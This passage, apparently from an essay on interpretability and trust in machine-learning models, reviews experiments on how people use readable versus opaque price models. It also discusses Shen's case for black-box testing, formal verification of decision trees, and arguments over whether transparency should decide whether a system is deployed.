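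After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two were unusual. One had three bathrooms and a single bedroom in 726 square feet, and the model overpriced this apartment because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of size.

The researchers looked at three outcomes:

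- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, even compared with people who saw a closed box. The average errors of the best and worst groups differed by $129,000, when the average apartment cost $1.2 million.
- **Following the model.** On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had simply adopted the model's predictions. People who saw the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those who saw the closed eight-feature one, although they said they were slightly more confident in it.
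- **Correcting the model.** For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction. The model's price was $1.5 million, and the average estimate in the clear two-feature group was $1.48 million.

A second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels gave much the same results. In a third, with 1,000 people, participants estimated every price before they saw the model and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

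weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again, seeing the clear two-feature model made no significant difference to how closely people followed it. But this time, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting the prices of the overpriced apartments.

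Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout. In the earlier experiments, people who could guess the model's inflated price may also have anchored on their own guess. A fourth experiment with 800 people therefore dropped the guessing step and warned half of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but only when there was no warning.

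A clear model can make its mistakes harder to spot, but a simple warning removes the effect. The participants were laypeople who judged one prediction after another, whereas in verification an expert can study the whole rule before anyone uses it. Still, the coefficient for bathrooms was on the screen, and many participants missed the obvious conclusion. Publishing a readable rule therefore does not guarantee that someone will find its faults. A solver could have found the problem from a specification such as "no apartment under 800 square feet is worth more than $1.4 million", but somebody would have had to write that specification.

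### Explanations compared with the model itself

These experiments compared visible coefficients with hidden ones, not an interpretable model with a black box plus an explanation. The bail study by Lakkaraju and Bastani comes closer, because some students saw the readable classifier itself and others saw a surrogate. Those who read the classifier trusted it far less than those who saw a flattering surrogate, and their distrust was justified because the classifier used race and gender. The study had no good classifier, so it cannot show whether reading one would raise trust.

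More recent work shows why researchers should not measure success by how much people trust or agree with a model. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), textual explanations did not significantly change how accurate participants thought the system was. That result is hard to judge without knowing whether their opinion should have changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews existing measures and separates plain reliance, such as how often people agree with the model, from over-reliance on wrong advice and under-reliance on correct advice.

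Suppose that a doctor and a model disagree about 30 patients, and that the doctor is wrong about 20 of them and the model about the other 10. If an explanation persuades her to adopt the model's answer every time, agreement reaches 100 per cent and she makes 10 fewer mistakes overall, but she also abandons 10 correct diagnoses. A better explanation would have persuaded her only in the 20 cases where the model was right.

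*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a study without human participants, defends black boxes that come with explanations. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how well they predict. The black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90.0 per cent for an additive model fitted directly to the true labels. The predictors built from the explanations came close to the black box, so the paper concludes that a user of the black box keeps its accuracy and gives up little of what the interpretable model would have shown. This is a reasonable argument for a user who wants a general picture of the model, but it does not help a user who needs a proof, because a good average score does not establish a property on every input.

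### Shen's case for black-box testing

Shen argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in AI, while being able to run the model is both. His argument has four main steps:

1. A classifier is a tool that always gives the same output for the same input. Trusting it means expecting it to behave in a certain way.
2. People can write down the behaviour they want as a "contract", which specifies the inputs, the tasks and what counts as success. A model's trustworthiness is the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour.
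3. Anyone who can run the model at will can test it on any data and any task. This is enough to judge whether it will fulfil the contract, so nobody needs to see inside.
4. For complex models, reading is not enough without testing. Engineers run their programs as well as reading them, and regulators want trials of a drug as well as a theory of how it works.

The claim that trust is about behaviour fits the argument for functional equivalence, because a proof about how one model behaves also holds for any equivalent model, even if only one of them is readable.

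People may not be able to write down everything they want from a model. Shen admits that interpretability helps when a contract is incomplete, but he would rather have people improve the contract than rely on reading the model. A hospital can prove that the model follows the rules its doctors have written, and also ask the doctors to read the model for anything they forgot.

The claim that running the model is enough holds only for some contracts. If the contract requires the model to be right for 95 per cent of patients, a random sample can provide good evidence. But a sample cannot show that low oxygen will always trigger the alarm. Shen acknowledges that testing can take enormous effort in practice, but on a large domain no realistic number of queries can establish such a guarantee without some knowledge of the model's form.

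Stronger evidence comes from knowing how a model is built, as one of Shen's own examples shows. A network of self-attention layers without position information, followed by averaging, gives the same output whatever the order of its inputs. People can tell from the design that this holds for every input, without running the network. Similarly, a solver uses a model's weights to prove a safety rule. Shen's highest level of access includes both seeing a model's internals and understanding them, but a solver only needs access to the internals. He is therefore right that a proof does not require a human-readable model, as the verified tree ensembles and neural networks show, though it does require more than permission to submit queries.

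*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) takes a similar position on AI policy. It distinguishes access to a model's behaviour from access to its documentation or internals, and proposes that existing voluntary arrangements for testing models before release should include examining their mechanisms.

Shen concedes that his last step has an exception, since knowing the internals can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple. For example, reading the four leaves of a small alarm tree proves that low oxygen triggers the alarm. His point that some programs have properties nobody can determine from their code doesn't apply to trees, because a tree has finitely many leaves and a solver can always check a safety rule on each of them. The warning he quotes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth is more relevant. Knuth told users to beware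 of bugs in code that he had "only proved… correct, not tried". A hospital that has proved a rule about its tree should still test the installed alarm, because the software may not implement the tree correctly.

Shen adds that a black box is more trustworthy than a weaker transparent model if it fulfils the contract better. This follows from his definition but doesn't settle what the contract contains. A hospital might require both 90 per cent accuracy and a proof that low oxygen always triggers the alarm. If a neural network meets only the accuracy requirement and a small tree meets only the proof requirement, neither should go into use.

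### Whether transparency should decide deployment

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues against the idea that nobody should deploy an AI system until people can explain its internals. It accepts that such explanations are useful evidence and objects only to making them the deciding condition for deployment.

A system's ability varies between similar tasks. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex management problem, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use rather than to a model in general. A directly learned model fits this requirement easily because developers usually train it for one task. It still needs permission for each use, since a decision tree that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients.

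The other reason is that societies have long relied on experts whose minds nobody can inspect. A surgeon needs training, a licence and supervision, and can lose the right to operate, but no regulator demands a theory of how she thinks. The comparison is persuasive where the best available system is opaque. It is weaker where an equally accurate readable model exists, because a hospital can then choose a system it can inspect, which it cannot do with surgeons. A licence also rests on evidence about past performance, which does not prove that a surgeon will follow a rule for every possible patient, so it cannot replace a proof where one is needed.

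The paper also cites evidence that understanding a system does not guarantee control over it. In one clinical study, researchers could detect information about hazards inside a language model 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it. This is a serious problem for people who study large networks after training, but a small tree does not have it, because a developer can relabel a wrong leaf and use a solver to check the whole tree again. When the paddle in the toy Pong game missed the ball, adding one question to the tree fixed the error.

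The paper proposes replacing transparency with six requirements for each use of a system: a defined domain, a way to check outputs, monitoring after release, a responsible party, a way for people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each scores 1 if it is in place and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hospital with a perfectly verified alarm but no monitoring would score 0, which is a fair criticism of treating a proof as sufficient. Monitoring is often missing. A 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of performance after release.

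This scheme includes formal proofs as one way to check outputs, so the paper does not reject verification. It mostly discusses explaining the mechanisms of large networks and says little about choosing a readable model from the start. Such a model can make some of the six requirements easier to meet. For example, a loan applicant who knows the rule behind her refusal can see whether the bank entered her income wrongly and name the error in her appeal.
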